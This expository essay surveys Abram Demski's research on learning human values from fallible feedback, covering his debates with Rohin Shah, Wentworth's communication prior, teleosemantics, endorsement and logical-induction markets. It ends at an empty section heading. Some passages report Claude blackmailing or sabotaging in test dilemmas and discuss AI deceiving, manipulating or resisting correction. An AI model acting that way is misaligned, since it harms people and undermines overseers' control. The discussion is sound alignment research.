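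- A single system has to answer questions about every level, and it has to be compact, so it will probably use the same machinery for many of them.

He explained the last of these by tracing the effects of feedback on a third-level judgement. Suppose the assistant compares two ways of judging letters and prefers the one that gives flattering letters high marks, and its owner objects. Candidate systems with the same preference lose points in the next round of selection. If a weakness for flattery caused the mistake, it probably also affects how those systems write letters and judge them, so removing them improves the lower levels too. Her objection is also an example of a fourth-level judgement, so candidates that would have made the same objection gain points. A good fifth level would approve of fourth-level judgements like hers, and so on upwards.

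This explains how feedback could spread but does not guarantee that it will. A compact system can also save space by handling the higher levels badly, and nobody would notice if people never tested those levels. Shah had taken "levels" to mean depths in the tree of quantilizations, and he could not see how feedback at one depth would affect the others. Demski admitted that he had not explained this in the post. Shah then said that most of the explanation made sense, or at least sounded as if it might be true.

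### Does the order of feedback matter?

Shah's next objection concerned mistakes made early in training. If the first few pieces of feedback determine how the system interprets everything after them, one bad lesson could produce a system that ignores all later feedback. He thought that any system meant to learn at every level faced a dilemma:

- If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock the system into a bad outcome.
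- If the order doesn't matter, the system cannot consistently get better at interpreting feedback over time.

Demski's answer was to restart training whenever new feedback arrives, as he had already suggested for the early stages. The first round would again read all the feedback literally, and later rounds would reread all of it with more understanding, so the order in which people sent their messages would not matter. If the process settles, the result is in a sense what the designers would have got by using the best interpretation from the start. Constant restarts would be impractical, but he wanted only to show that designers don't have to choose between the two sides of Shah's dilemma.

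An example with three messages shows how much this solves. Suppose the owner tells her assistant:

- A, in the morning: "My evening comments are unreliable."
- B, in the evening: "My evening comments are as good as any others."
- C, in the evening: "The letter to my landlord was too blunt."

If the assistant learns from each message as it arrives, what it learns depends on the order of the messages. If A comes first, the assistant disregards B and C and keeps writing blunt letters. If A comes last, the assistant has already learned from C, and B gives it a reason to doubt A.

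Now suppose it restarts with all three messages. There are four candidate systems, equally common in the safe distribution, and each gets one point for every message it agrees with. Each round picks the system with the most points, breaking ties at random. The first round counts every message. In later rounds, a system that trusts evening comments also counts every message when it judges the candidates, while a system that distrusts them counts only A.

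| Evening comments | Letters to the landlord | Points if all messages count | Points if only A counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Gentle | 2 (B and C) | 0 |
| Trusts | Blunt | 1 (B) | 0 |
| Distrusts | Gentle | 2 (A and C) | 1 |
| Distrusts | Blunt | 1 (A) | 1 |

In the first round, the two gentle systems tie, so each is chosen half the time, whatever order the messages came in. If the trusting one supplies the value function for the second round, the two gentle systems tie again. If the distrustful one supplies it, the two distrustful systems tie, one gentle and one blunt.

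The share of systems that are both trusting and gentle therefore halves every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, and is about 3% by the fifth. By then about 47% of the systems write blunt letters, even though the only message about letters was a complaint that one was too blunt.

Restarting makes the order of messages irrelevant, as Demski said, but a bad interpretation that survives the first round can still take over. Shah suggested a similar problem, that the first few pieces of feedback determine the first set of selected systems, which might then lock in a bad way of reading everything else. Demski replied that this was wrong for a system that restarts, because all the feedback so far determines the first set.

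The owner in the example can still correct the result if she notices the problem and is able to restart training. Suppose she notices the blunt letters and marks as bad any system that ignores her evening comments. If she does this in the evening and training continues from the fifth round, about 97% of the systems will ignore her. If training restarts, the trusting and gentle system gets 3 points and no other gets more than 2, so it wins the first round and every later round.

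Demski also wanted the first value function to favour systems whose own value functions resemble it. That would have broken the tie in favour of the trusting system from the start. But the more weight designers give to this resemblance, the less free later systems are to correct an overly literal reading.

Shah and Demski did not resolve their disagreement. Shah wrote that he still didn't understand the answer and suspected a deeper misunderstanding about what the proposal was. To find it, he would have to write the system out in pseudocode and restate his objection in terms of its variables. He didn't expect this to teach them anything conceptually new, and Demski replied that this was fair.

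### A crude training rule and a careful learner

Shah also pointed out that simply treating feedback as uncertain often helps. His example was Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in research on learning preferences. It assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. If R(a) is how much a person values option a, the probability that she chooses it is proportional to:

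exp(β × R(a))

The number β measures how reliable she is. If one letter is worth 2 to her, another is worth 1, and β is 1, she picks the better letter about 73% of the time.

Demski considered this a perfect example of a rule that works well for current systems but would eventually fail. Under this model, the most valuable option is always the most probable one. If someone files her tax return late nine years out of ten, the model implies that she prefers filing late, for any positive β. Research on human biases describes many situations where the mistake is more common than the right answer. Shah agreed completely, and said that designers should update the rule as their systems become more capable.

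But Shah also argued that a flawed training rule does not necessarily produce a flawed agent. OpenAI had used the Boltzmann model and people's comparisons of summaries to train a system to summarise text. Developers could train a language model the same way to work out what people mean by their instructions. The trained model could apply this skill at every level, much as people do, even though the training rule has no account of levels. Shah expected the remaining difficulties to be mostly about inner alignment, such as whether the model had learned the intended concept. He asked what Demski's proposal would add to learning from comparisons.

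Demski answered that learning from comparisons cannot allow for errors that people recognise in themselves, such as judging more harshly just before lunch. An assistant might learn that its owner is unfair at that time of day, but if training rewards it for predicting her choices, it loses points whenever it instead gives the answer she would have given after lunch. He did not deny that a crude rule could produce a good interpreter. He also thought it plausible that his proposal would depend on other people's solutions to important alignment problems, and that those solutions might be enough without it.

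Recent experiments at Anthropic give some support to both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI's responses in the examples also included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

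Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own dilemmas, worked just as well. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment. By contrast, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

Ordinary training can therefore teach something that carries over to new situations, as Shah expected, but examples of good behaviour alone were not enough. The reasoning was part of the model's visible answers, so training on it did not provide the feedback on the model's internal workings that Demski wanted. Lindsey gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

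### Does a method have to work at every scale?

Demski asked whether any fixed way of interpreting feedback could remain reliable as systems became arbitrarily capable. Shah thought none could, but he denied that anyone needs one. He wanted developers to be able to notice when a method stops working, fix it and continue. He thought it would be enough for a method to work on systems well beyond human ability, because people could then use those systems to help design the next generation.

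One of his examples was a classifier that checks whether the current situation is on a list of approved ones. If it is, the agent acts; otherwise, a safe but less useful policy takes over. The letter-writing assistant might be free to answer tradespeople, for instance, but have to leave letters about money to its owner. Developers would extend the list over time. When this method reached its limits, the assistant would be unable to do some task, which is much better than doing it disastrously. But the classifier itself has to recognise unfamiliar situations, and Shah imagined that it would share most of its network with the agent, so one fault could affect both.

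Shah acknowledged that his approach fails if a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop people from correcting it. The approach also requires people to be able to see what is going wrong. Lindsey reports growing concern that this will become harder, because more of a model's thinking happens outside its written reasoning.

In his main reply, which was about safety standards, Demski objected to "we're probably fine" as part of any serious argument. He said researchers should instead give a probability or say what further research would make them confident enough. Otherwise, he thought, people tend to settle for whatever they can get away with. Combining many such arguments also doesn't produce a reliable conclusion. If a plan depends on 20 independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only about 36%.

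Shah agreed that the phrase was not enough evidence for an argument, and called it an offhand remark in a newsletter where space was short. But he was not convinced that AI safety needs the standards of computer security, where designers assume that an intelligent opponent will find any weakness. The aim in AI safety is to avoid building such an opponent. As far as he could tell, the case for the stricter standard rested on a few fictional parables. He also said that examples of real failures would probably not persuade him unless someone accounted for how they were selected.

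They also disagreed about how dangerous a system slightly more intelligent than any human would be. Demski worried that even somewhat wrong values could do great harm in such a system, because small advantages can bring disproportionate influence. A system that wrote slightly better than any human author might change what large numbers of people value, and could also steer alignment research in a bad direction. Shah asked why history's most powerful people with terrible values had not threatened humanity's survival. Demski answered mainly that they lived in less dangerous times and had not grown up inside an AI laboratory.

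Shah's more important objection was that this scenario begins after developers have released a misaligned system. Before release, they could examine its thinking, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help understand later ones. He expected any harmful tendency that survived all this to have little effect.

Demski replied that developers might misjudge how capable the system was. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It imitated any particular person only moderately well, but it could imitate a much wider variety of people than any one person could, so he thought it was more intelligent than its answers suggested. Tools that work on a system five times as intelligent as a person are useful only if developers know that the system is no more intelligent than that. If it is more intelligent, its earlier versions may not be able to help them examine it.

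Shah then said that he shouldn't have used a specific multiple of human intelligence. He suggested that the crux was whether researchers can develop techniques that keep working while computing power, model size and data grow by N orders of magnitude, and whether N stays roughly the same as systems grow. If N is always about 3, developers can make a system about 1,000 times larger before they need a better technique, and then do the same again. If N shrinks as systems become more capable, developers will eventually take a step that is too large for their technique. Neither of them offered a way to measure N.

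Demski doubted that safety standards were the real source of their disagreement. He argued that even on Shah's plan, designers would gradually do less by hand. They would optimise a loss function instead of writing safe policies, then use value learning instead of writing loss functions, and then have the machine learn how to learn instead of inventing better forms of value learning themselves. At some point they would want to automate these steps too. He saw his own work as looking further ahead along the same path. His argument is a good reason to study learning at every level, but it doesn't show that designers need such learning before they build the next system.

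### The review of June 2021

In the January exchange, Demski admitted that he had not yet explained well why all the criteria mattered or how they fit together. He tried to do so in March in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. In June, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy reviewed the original proposal as part of an experiment in giving Alignment Forum posts something like academic peer review. Jérémy wrote the review and the other two approved it.

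He observed that *Learning Normativity* argues that the criteria describe something useful, but not that safety depends on them, so a reader could dismiss them as nice to have. Demski had already answered this criticism in March, as Jérémy acknowledged. But the four arguments mostly explain what a system that met the criteria could do. They do not show that a system with a fixed but good enough way of interpreting feedback would fail, which was the point Shah had disputed.

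Demski had only partly answered the objection that language has no single correct usage. Jérémy argued that people who lay down rules for a language usually have a social or political aim, and that a child doesn't need to look for such rules to speak. Standards also vary with the task. Newspapers differ in how they expect writers to treat facts, and readers of different kinds of fiction accept different departures from reality. A machine could be better than people at many of these tasks without coming closer to one ideal use of English.

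*Learning Normativity* describes norms as the result of complex negotiation between people, so different groups could settle on different norms. The criteria do not require a single standard. A system could learn that a complaint and a letter of condolence have different norms, and still treat all feedback about them as fallible. But Demski had also written as if a machine could surpass people at grammar, argument and storytelling by following the norms of language better than they do. Jérémy's objection is strongest for storytelling, where two good readers may want opposite things. Demski's earlier reply, that the problem would remain even if English stopped changing, addresses change over time but not variety.

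Demski had done the least to answer Jérémy's complaint that the proposal leaves "feedback" and "process" undefined. The second model includes concrete examples of process-level feedback, and Demski's account of the third-level judgement describes how feedback at one level would affect the others. But these are examples within one design, and he already doubted that quantilizers were the right basis for it. He had no general definition that would apply to a different kind of learner.

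None of the proposal's ways of dealing with the endless levels satisfied the reviewers, but they did not consider it a failure, since they did not expect a research agenda to solve the problems it describes. They found it a thought-provoking account of a difficult class of open problems and hoped it would lead to interesting results.

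## 2020 to 2023: models of what feedback means

Neither of Demski's models explained what feedback means. Between November 2020 and December 2023, he and some of his readers worked on the more basic question of how a message, a value or a belief comes to be about anything.

### Feedback as a message

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had thought about the same problem a few years earlier, and he described his solution in the comments on *Learning Normativity*. Wentworth (2020) sets it out in full in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*. He argues that a learner should assume the person is trying to tell it something, so her choice of one message over another is also evidence. He calls this assumption a communication prior.

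One of his examples comes from Codenames, a board game in which a player gives a one-word hint and a partner works out which words on the table it refers to. Suppose the hint is "blue", and the partner has narrowed the possibilities down to two pairs, "sky" with "sapphire" and "sky" with "water". Someone who meant sky and water would probably have said "weather", so the partner should guess sky and sapphire.

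To put numbers on this, suppose that the two pairs are equally likely at first, and that "weather" fits only sky and water. Taken literally, "blue" leaves each pair with a probability of 1/2. A perfectly careful player who meant sky and water would always say "weather", so "blue" would make sky and sapphire certain. Real players are less careful. If a player who means sky and water thinks of "weather" only 80% of the time and otherwise says "blue", while a player who means sky and sapphire always says "blue", then:

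P(sky and sapphire, given "blue") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

Wentworth's main example shows how the reasoning can continue for several steps. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and Bob has to work out which she has. She can send him only one of three messages.

| Alice's message | Taken literally | If Alice chose the message that best conveys her object |
|---|---|---|
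| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 1/2 each | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 1/3 each | Square |

Bob gets the last column by asking which message would have given Alice's object the highest probability in the middle column. Asking the same question about the last column doesn't change the answers here, so the process has reached a fixed point.

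As in Demski's models, there can be many fixed points. Suppose two hints each fit the same two objects equally well. The players could agree that the first hint means the first object, or that it means the second, and either convention is stable once both players know it. If they start from the literal meanings, they won't arrive at either convention, because each hint will remain equally likely to mean either object.

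For alignment, the messages would include training data, and Wentworth suggested that a system could also treat its own source code as a message. If its programmers had made a small mistake, it might recognise that the program they wrote was not quite the one they meant. He hoped that any starting point close enough to the intended one would lead to the same result. But he said the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment", because the system still needs a good enough model of a person and some way of referring to that person's values.

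Demski thought the proposal captured something his own model lacked entirely, but that it was the wrong place to start, because designers would have to build in a particular model of communication that the system could never get beyond. He wanted to work out first what it means to learn at every level, and then teach the system about communication as part of its general education. He allowed that treating the source code as a message might let the system revise the built-in model, but this seemed very difficult to him. Wentworth largely agreed in the comments on *Learning Normativity*, saying that his strategy relied heavily on the system outgrowing its first model of communication and that "we have essentially no theory to back that up".

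In the Codenames example, the built-in model might wrongly assume that everyone who means sky and water says "weather". After hearing "blue", the learner would then give sky and water a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it. One reader of Wentworth's post mentioned research finding that taking people literally can be more robust, presumably because it doesn't rule out things they sometimes mean. Wentworth pointed out the opposite risk, that a system able to override every assumption has nothing to fall back on when it starts too far from the intended interpretation.

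Later work on Codenames partly answers Demski's objection. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (Bills et al., 2025) describes players that infer from a partner's behaviour how the partner relates words to each other and how many steps ahead the partner reasons. These players did better in experiments where word meanings were uncertain. They can revise their model of a particular partner, which is the kind of reinterpretation Demski wanted. But the researchers still chose the range of possible partners, and the players cannot learn that a partner lies outside it.

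### Meaning when speakers are not honest

People who give feedback don't always try to communicate the truth. The owner of the letter-writing assistant, for example, might praise a dull letter to encourage the assistant. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a 2020 post by Zack Davis, explains why the standard mathematical model of communication has trouble with such cases. The model is a game in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the meaning of a signal is how it changes the receiver's probabilities. Suppose someone says "dog" and points to a dog four times out of five, and to a tree the rest of the time. In the model, "dog" then means "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2", so the speaker never says anything false, even though it seems natural to say that "dog" means dog and that the speaker is lying a fifth of the time.

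Demski replied to Davis in *Signalling & Simulacra* in November 2020. As he later summarised it in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), he argued that the model cannot define lying or separate a remark's literal meaning from what it implies. Suppose Alice wonders why she no longer sees Cedrick, and Bob tells her that Cedrick is married now. She infers that the marriage is somehow an obstacle. Perhaps Cedrick is too busy, or Bob thinks it would be improper for him to visit a single woman. Bob said none of this, but under the model, all of it is part of the remark's meaning.

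As a remedy, Davis had discussed defining the literal meaning of a signal as what it would convey if the speaker and listener had the same goals. Demski found this promising but saw two problems. It is hard to say what "our interests are not aligned" would mean in a situation where they are. And Bob's remark carries the same implications even if he and Alice want exactly the same thing.

Demski also noticed that worked examples such as Wentworth's give the players concepts like "square" and "triangle" from the start. If a symbol means only what it makes probable, it is unclear where such definite concepts come from. When a reader suggested treating meaning as hidden information for the listener to infer, Demski answered that a machine would first need a theory of what it was inferring, some perfectly reliable examples, or another way to get the information.

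This is a problem for reinterpretable feedback. A learner can conclude that the label "cat" is wrong because whether a picture shows a cat doesn't depend on who labels it. To conclude that the owner pressed the button wrongly, it needs a similar fact about whether the letter was good, but the presses were supposed to teach it what "good" means. *Signalling & Simulacra* identifies this gap but suggests only that the answer has something to do with learning normativity.

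One reader answered that people hold each other responsible for what they assert, but can't enforce everything a sentence makes probable, because too few sentences would then be left to describe every situation. They have to choose which of a sentence's associations to enforce, and those become its literal meaning. It also helps if people can combine the literal meanings of several sentences in one chain of reasoning. On this view, a false label breaks an enforced rule even if the mistake is common. A learner would still have to use unreliable evidence to find out which associations people enforce.

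The same reader wrote more about applying normativity to language learning, apparently in *Learning Normativity: Language* (February 2021). That post is not part of *Pointing at Normativity*, Demski's sequence of his own posts on the project.

### Values that refer to a person's model of the world

A learner may know exactly what someone means by a word and still have nothing in its own model of the world that corresponds to it. Wentworth had pointed out that this is a general problem for value learning, because people mostly care about latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees and other people. Demski responded in January 2021 with a post also called *The Pointers Problem*, which separates this difficulty from several related ones.

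His main example is depression. People usually talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose people could only understand it as one condition, while an AI system understood all the separate problems but had no concept of depression. If people wanted to eliminate depression, the system could fail them by convincing them it was gone, or by adopting their cruder model and treating patients less well than it could.

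Wentworth had suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objected that there might be no good translation, in which case the system should recognise this and not act on the least bad one. He proposed considering the problem from the point of view of the people who want help. They need to believe that the system's estimates of depression are reliably correlated with the truth as they understand it, but the estimates don't have to match their own.

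Training an assistant to agree with a person's judgements can favour a less accurate assistant. Suppose a woman judges correctly 70% of the time whether a friend is depressed, and an assistant is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of hers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. An assistant that copied her judgements would agree with her every time but be right only 70% of the time.

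Demski imagines a psychiatrist who is also well trained in philosophy and has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. She can still reasonably trust someone else's judgement of depression more than her own. A latent variable such as depression may not exist objectively, so people have to decide what would count as a more accurate model of it. Demski regards this decision as part of normativity.

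People sometimes don't know what they would want to happen to their values if their beliefs changed. Demski describes someone whose whole morality, including her reasons for being honest and for not murdering relatives, is based on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learned that ghosts don't exist, she might keep her old rules without the explanation, drop every rule that depended on ghosts, or try to work out which rules she would have accepted anyway. She would eventually do something, but she doesn't trust her first reaction, so a system should not take it as evidence of her true values. One reader doubted that this was a serious concern, because most people's values don't depend on a single belief.

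Demski wanted feedback to keep its meaning when a system changes its concepts, and *The Pointers Problem* specifies more exactly what the system should preserve. But he did not define reliable correlation mathematically. A system under strong pressure to seem like a better judge might also learn to win people's confidence without judging any better. People could inspect its design for signs of this, as Demski suggested, but they would need a way to recognise deception in it.

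Demski also discussed a harder version of the manipulation problem, in which designers cannot rule out manipulation whatever they do. The most promising idea he knew of, which he thought came from Stuart Armstrong, was to have the system plan as if its actions could not influence people's values. This could produce strange plans. Suppose the system must not manipulate Sally, and she and Ben are in the same room and respond to persuasion in the same way. The system would plan as if its words would change Ben's mind but not hers, although they would affect both. He again suggested process-level feedback as an alternative.

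### Meaning as what a symbol is optimised to reflect

Demski doesn't explain in any of these posts why he moved from models of learning to theories of meaning. He came closest in a comment on *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, where he wrote that a better theory of meaning might lead to a much better definition of communication. It might also help settle which concepts a system's beliefs should use to represent human values.

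In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski says that coming to accept a teleological theory of meaning was probably his biggest change of mind in the past year. Such theories trace the content of a mental representation to the function of whatever produces or uses it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. They usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection selected it to do. Demski's version covers any kind of optimisation, so a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

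Demski had previously thought of beliefs as a map and the world as the territory. But a map means something only to a reader who already has beliefs, and those beliefs must get their meaning from somewhere too. Correlation does not explain what makes a map about a city, because the city carries as much information about the map as the map does about the city. Optimisation does explain it, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the city and leaves the city as it is.

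The theory also allows for beliefs that are completely wrong. A blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London may have a detailed picture of his surroundings that doesn't fit them at all. On Demski's account, his beliefs are still about his surroundings because he formed them while trying to describe them. If a belief were instead about whatever it fits best, it would be hard to say that he had false beliefs about where he was.

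Demski uses a remark about untidy hair to separate literal meaning from implication. Suppose a man tells a friend that her hair is a mess, simply because it is striking. His words mean that her hair is a mess because he chose them to match what he saw. She may wonder whether he meant to insult her or felt close enough to tease her, but he didn't choose the words to convey either.

The distinction is less clear for a more tactful speaker, who also considers what his words will imply. Lying is also a hard case, because a liar chooses words for the belief they will produce rather than their accuracy. Demski therefore gave up on finding a single meaning for each utterance. He distinguished what a speaker wants an audience to believe, what a speaker is trying to represent accurately, and what a word means to a whole community. A community's language is a kind of shared map, which its members maintain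 by exposing lies and by correcting people's usage even when everyone understood the speaker.

For the letter-writing assistant, this gives the owner's button press a meaning, so a press can be mistaken. If she generally tries to press the button only for good letters, then a press means that the letter is good, and the random presses she makes just before lunch are mistakes. But she also presses the button to change the assistant's behavior, as when she praises a dull letter to encourage the assistant. The assistant would need to tell these presses apart from the ones that mean the letter is good, and *Teleosemantics!* gives no procedure for doing so.

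The problem is more serious if people choose everything they say for its consequences, because then nothing they say would have meaning in this sense. Demski did not accept that conclusion, and thought people could make accuracy a stable goal in particular circumstances, even while pursuing other aims. But he wanted a more detailed account of how. The same question arises for AI systems, since a highly capable one might also deceive people whenever that suited its goals.

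Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, concerns the theory's reliance on history. Swampman is a philosopher's example of a perfect copy of a man, formed by chance. No process has optimised his thoughts to match anything, so the theory seems to imply that they mean nothing, although he talks and acts exactly like the original. A reader objected that one could describe Swampman as if something had optimised his thoughts, but that this would abandon the claim that history determines meaning.

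### Endorsement

To say what a symbol is optimised for, Demski needed a definition of optimisation. He gave one in December 2023 in *Meaning and Agency*, which starts from one agent's opinion of another. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about X if she would adopt his probability on learning it, which was Demski's earlier condition for trusting another person's beliefs:

P_Alice(X, given "P_Bob(X) = p") = p

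Suppose somebody tosses a coin and only Bob sees how it lands. Alice still gives heads a probability of 1/2, but she would adopt Bob's belief if she learned it. She only has to think that he knows more about the coin than she does, not that he is infallible.

Beliefs are not enough to describe decisions. If a prize is behind one of three numbered doors, an expected door number of 2 could mean that Bob favours door 2 or that he has no idea. Demski therefore extended the definition to choices. Alice sees Bob as pursuing a goal U if, on learning that he chose a, she would choose a herself if she were pursuing U:

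Alice's best choice for U, given "Bob chose a" = a

For example, a passenger may not know which turns a taxi driver should take to the airport, but she would copy his route if she had to drive there. On this definition, seeing someone as an agent means thinking his choices serve some goal better than one's own would.

Endorsing a belief then becomes a special case in which the goal is accuracy. Suppose that Alice, after hearing Bob's opinion, thinks X has a probability of x. If she reports a probability of p and pays the square of her error as a penalty, she expects to pay:

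x(1 − p)² + (1 − x)p²

This is lowest when p = x, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If Bob has already reported x, she will repeat it. Demski says people see meaning where they see something optimised for accuracy in this way.

The quoted statement in the first formula is difficult for a learner to use, because Bob's belief has to be an event that Alice can recognise in her model. Someone therefore has to translate what Bob does into a probability. Suppose the assistant considers two readings of a press, "I am 90% sure this letter is good" and "I am 90% sure it is bad". If it considers them equally likely to be right, a press leaves the probability of a good letter at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it endorses neither reading. The definition can test an interpretation against the assistant's existing beliefs, but it can't supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and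 Mindermann had shown to be necessary.

A reader asked whether Alice could recognise only agents at least as capable as herself, since a strong chess player would not copy a weaker player's moves. An assistant that had become a better judge of letters than its owner would face the same problem. Demski proposed judging other agents from a more limited point of view, such as what Alice believed before she had learned anything, which he had already suggested in the post, or what she could work out with less time. He did not say how a learner should choose among these viewpoints.

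Another reader found a flaw in Demski's way of comparing advisers. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would follow Carol's advice even after hearing Bob's, but not the other way round. Demski expected such rankings to be consistent, though he had not checked. Suppose Alice has to guess a coin toss and can consult three advisers:

- Y looks at the coin and is right 75% of the time.
- Z looks at the coin and is right 99% of the time.
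- X says "1" if Z is wrong and "0" otherwise.

If Alice hears from X and Y, she follows Y, because X tells her nothing about the coin. If she hears from Y and Z, she follows Z. But if she hears from X and Z, and X says "1", she knows Z is wrong and does the opposite of what Z says. So Z ranks above Y, and Y above X, but Z doesn't rank above X. Demski wondered whether a different measure would avoid this. A third reader thought Demski should replace endorsement with some version of total trust, under which Alice would let Bob make all her decisions if she were certain he shared her basic preferences.

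Endorsement could also help with whole-process feedback. Demski speculates that if Alice endorses Bob's choices as serving her own goals, she should be willing to let him change her source code. An assistant that viewed its owner this way would have a reason to accept corrections to any part of itself. But Demski had not proved a representation theorem, which would show that agents who meet simple conditions on how they see each other must have beliefs and goals of a certain form. *Meaning and Agency* takes its notion of belief from other theories, and a complete version would have to derive it.

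### Legitimacy

An agent can endorse something it ought to reject. Demski uses "legitimacy" for what people care about when they judge a change of mind, and says it is to endorsement as goodness is to utility. A way of reasoning is legitimate if it reliably tends towards the truth, like correct mathematical proof or science done well. Wireheading and taking a pill that makes someone want to commit murder are not legitimate.

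People may also refuse legitimate changes. A child who hates mathematics homework may later be grateful for it because it led her to love the subject. People might never agree to some legitimate changes, even though they would be right to accept them. A system that acted only with people's endorsement would miss these changes. But if it acted on its own assessment of legitimacy, it could override people whenever its assessment differed from theirs.

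In his second model, Demski had faced this same conflict between listening to people and reinterpreting them. He suspected that legitimacy was a better target than endorsement, in some technical sense that nobody had yet worked out, but he thought designers could only aim at particular forms of endorsement and hope these were close enough. He believed that anyone who deliberately built a superintelligent system to override people's endorsement in selected cases would be imposing their own guess about legitimate values on everyone else.

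## 2024 to 2026: feedback on every belief, and theorems about trust

By 2021 Demski doubted that quantilizers could provide the learner he wanted, and he did not find an alternative in his later work on meaning. From 2024 he used logical induction, a mathematical model that represents a system's beliefs as prices in a market, to describe a learner in which people can correct any belief. But he put most of his effort into the related question of when one agent should trust another that it cannot check.

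### Recursive quantilizers against two rivals

Joel Saarinen doubts that there is one fixed set of human values for a machine to learn. It's usually fine to leave a party early, for example, but not if it's for your sister's wedding, and no list of values will cover every such case. In *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), he compared recursive quantilizers with two methods from philosophy that might help a machine choose well anyway.

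The first comes from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who study how people settle disputes when nobody can measure how much each of them wants something. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Each estimates how much is at stake for Alice compared with Bob. Alice puts the ratio at 2, so she thinks she should have the cookie, while Bob puts it at 0.8 and thinks he should. They take turns moving their estimates closer together. If they meet at 1.25, Alice gets the cookie, but if only Alice moves, they meet at 0.8 and Bob gets it. The result is a convention that could easily have been different.

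The second comes from Richard Pettigrew, who asks how someone should decide when her values will change. His answer is to take a weighted average over her past, present and future selves. In one of Saarinen's examples, a person is deciding how much of her income to save for retirement:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights | Average if the future self counts for half |
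|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.67 | 6 |

The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing them but no formula. For instance, a past self deserves more weight if it made sacrifices for the present one.

Saarinen judged the methods mainly by whether they lead to good behaviour and whether they leave values open to revision. He ranked Demski's recursive quantilizers first. Each round of that design is supposed to improve on the last, and designers can always add another. Narens and Skyrms explain how two people reach an agreement, but the two might agree to do something bad, such as rob a bank. Nothing in Pettigrew's method steers values in a good direction, and someone who expects to become an authoritarian would have to give that future self a say. Saarinen recommended developing Demski's design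 further and adding a way to compare how much different people want things, although he was unsure how to write the design as a program.

Saarinen's ranking depends on improvement from round to round, which Demski had been unable to establish. Saarinen had identified the only one of the three designs that is meant to improve, but that is not evidence that it would.

He planned a small experiment to test all three methods. As of October 2026, his page on LessWrong, the forum where he published the comparison, listed no results, and it is not known whether he ran the experiment.

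### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI introduced logical induction in 2016. It describes a reasoner that has not had time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

The model is a market in statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 corresponds to a probability of 70%. Each trader is a program that buys and sells shares based on their prices. Another program, the deductive process, searches for proofs. A statement's price goes to $1 when this program proves it and to zero when it refutes it.

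Suppose the market covers statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for digits nobody has calculated yet, each priced at $0.50. A trader notices that only about one digit in ten has been a 7 so far, and starts selling. It receives $0.50 a share and pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, so its average profit is $0.40 per share. As it gets richer, it can sell more, which pushes the price down towards $0.10. The market has then learned a sensible probability for digits it cannot yet calculate.

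A market is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can turn a limited stake into unlimited profit. The usual standard for rational beliefs is stricter, since it requires that a bookmaker can never make a guaranteed profit from them. That standard makes sense only if the bookmaker knows no more than the person he is betting against. A reasoner with limited time will always miss some consequences of its beliefs, so logical induction requires only that its mistakes are not easy to exploit forever.

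Traders correspond to hypotheses in Bayesian learning, and their money corresponds to probability. Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, a trader doesn't have to make predictions about everything. One that can predict only the digits of π can bet only on those. Demski had complained that a quantilizer could not easily combine experts who each understand part of the world, which a market does naturally.

### A trainer who can add any trader

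In 2024 Demski proposed that the person training such a system should be able to insert any trader into the market, which he calls complete feedback. He presents it as a simple, weak form of corrigibility, because she can change the system's beliefs in any way by adding a trader that bets accordingly.

Suppose the letter-writing assistant runs on a market of this kind. One of its traders, T, favours flattery and tries to buy ten shares in "this flattering letter is good" at $0.60 each. The owner inserts a trader, C, which calculates T's trade and makes the opposite one, so C sells ten shares.

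| | T | C | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Pays $6 | Receives $6 | $0 |
| If the statement turns out true | Receives $10 | Pays $10 | $0 |
| If it turns out false | Receives nothing | Pays nothing | $0 |

T's purchase would have pushed the price up, but C's sale pushes it down by the same amount, so T no longer affects what the assistant believes. The owner only needed to identify T and have C run a copy of it, without deleting T or fully understanding it.

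But if the statement turns out to be true, C loses $4. If C started with $20, it would run out of money after five such losses, and T could then influence prices again. Demski suggests that the owner could also change the traders' money directly, or that traders could bet on how much influence other traders should have.

### What rewards leave out

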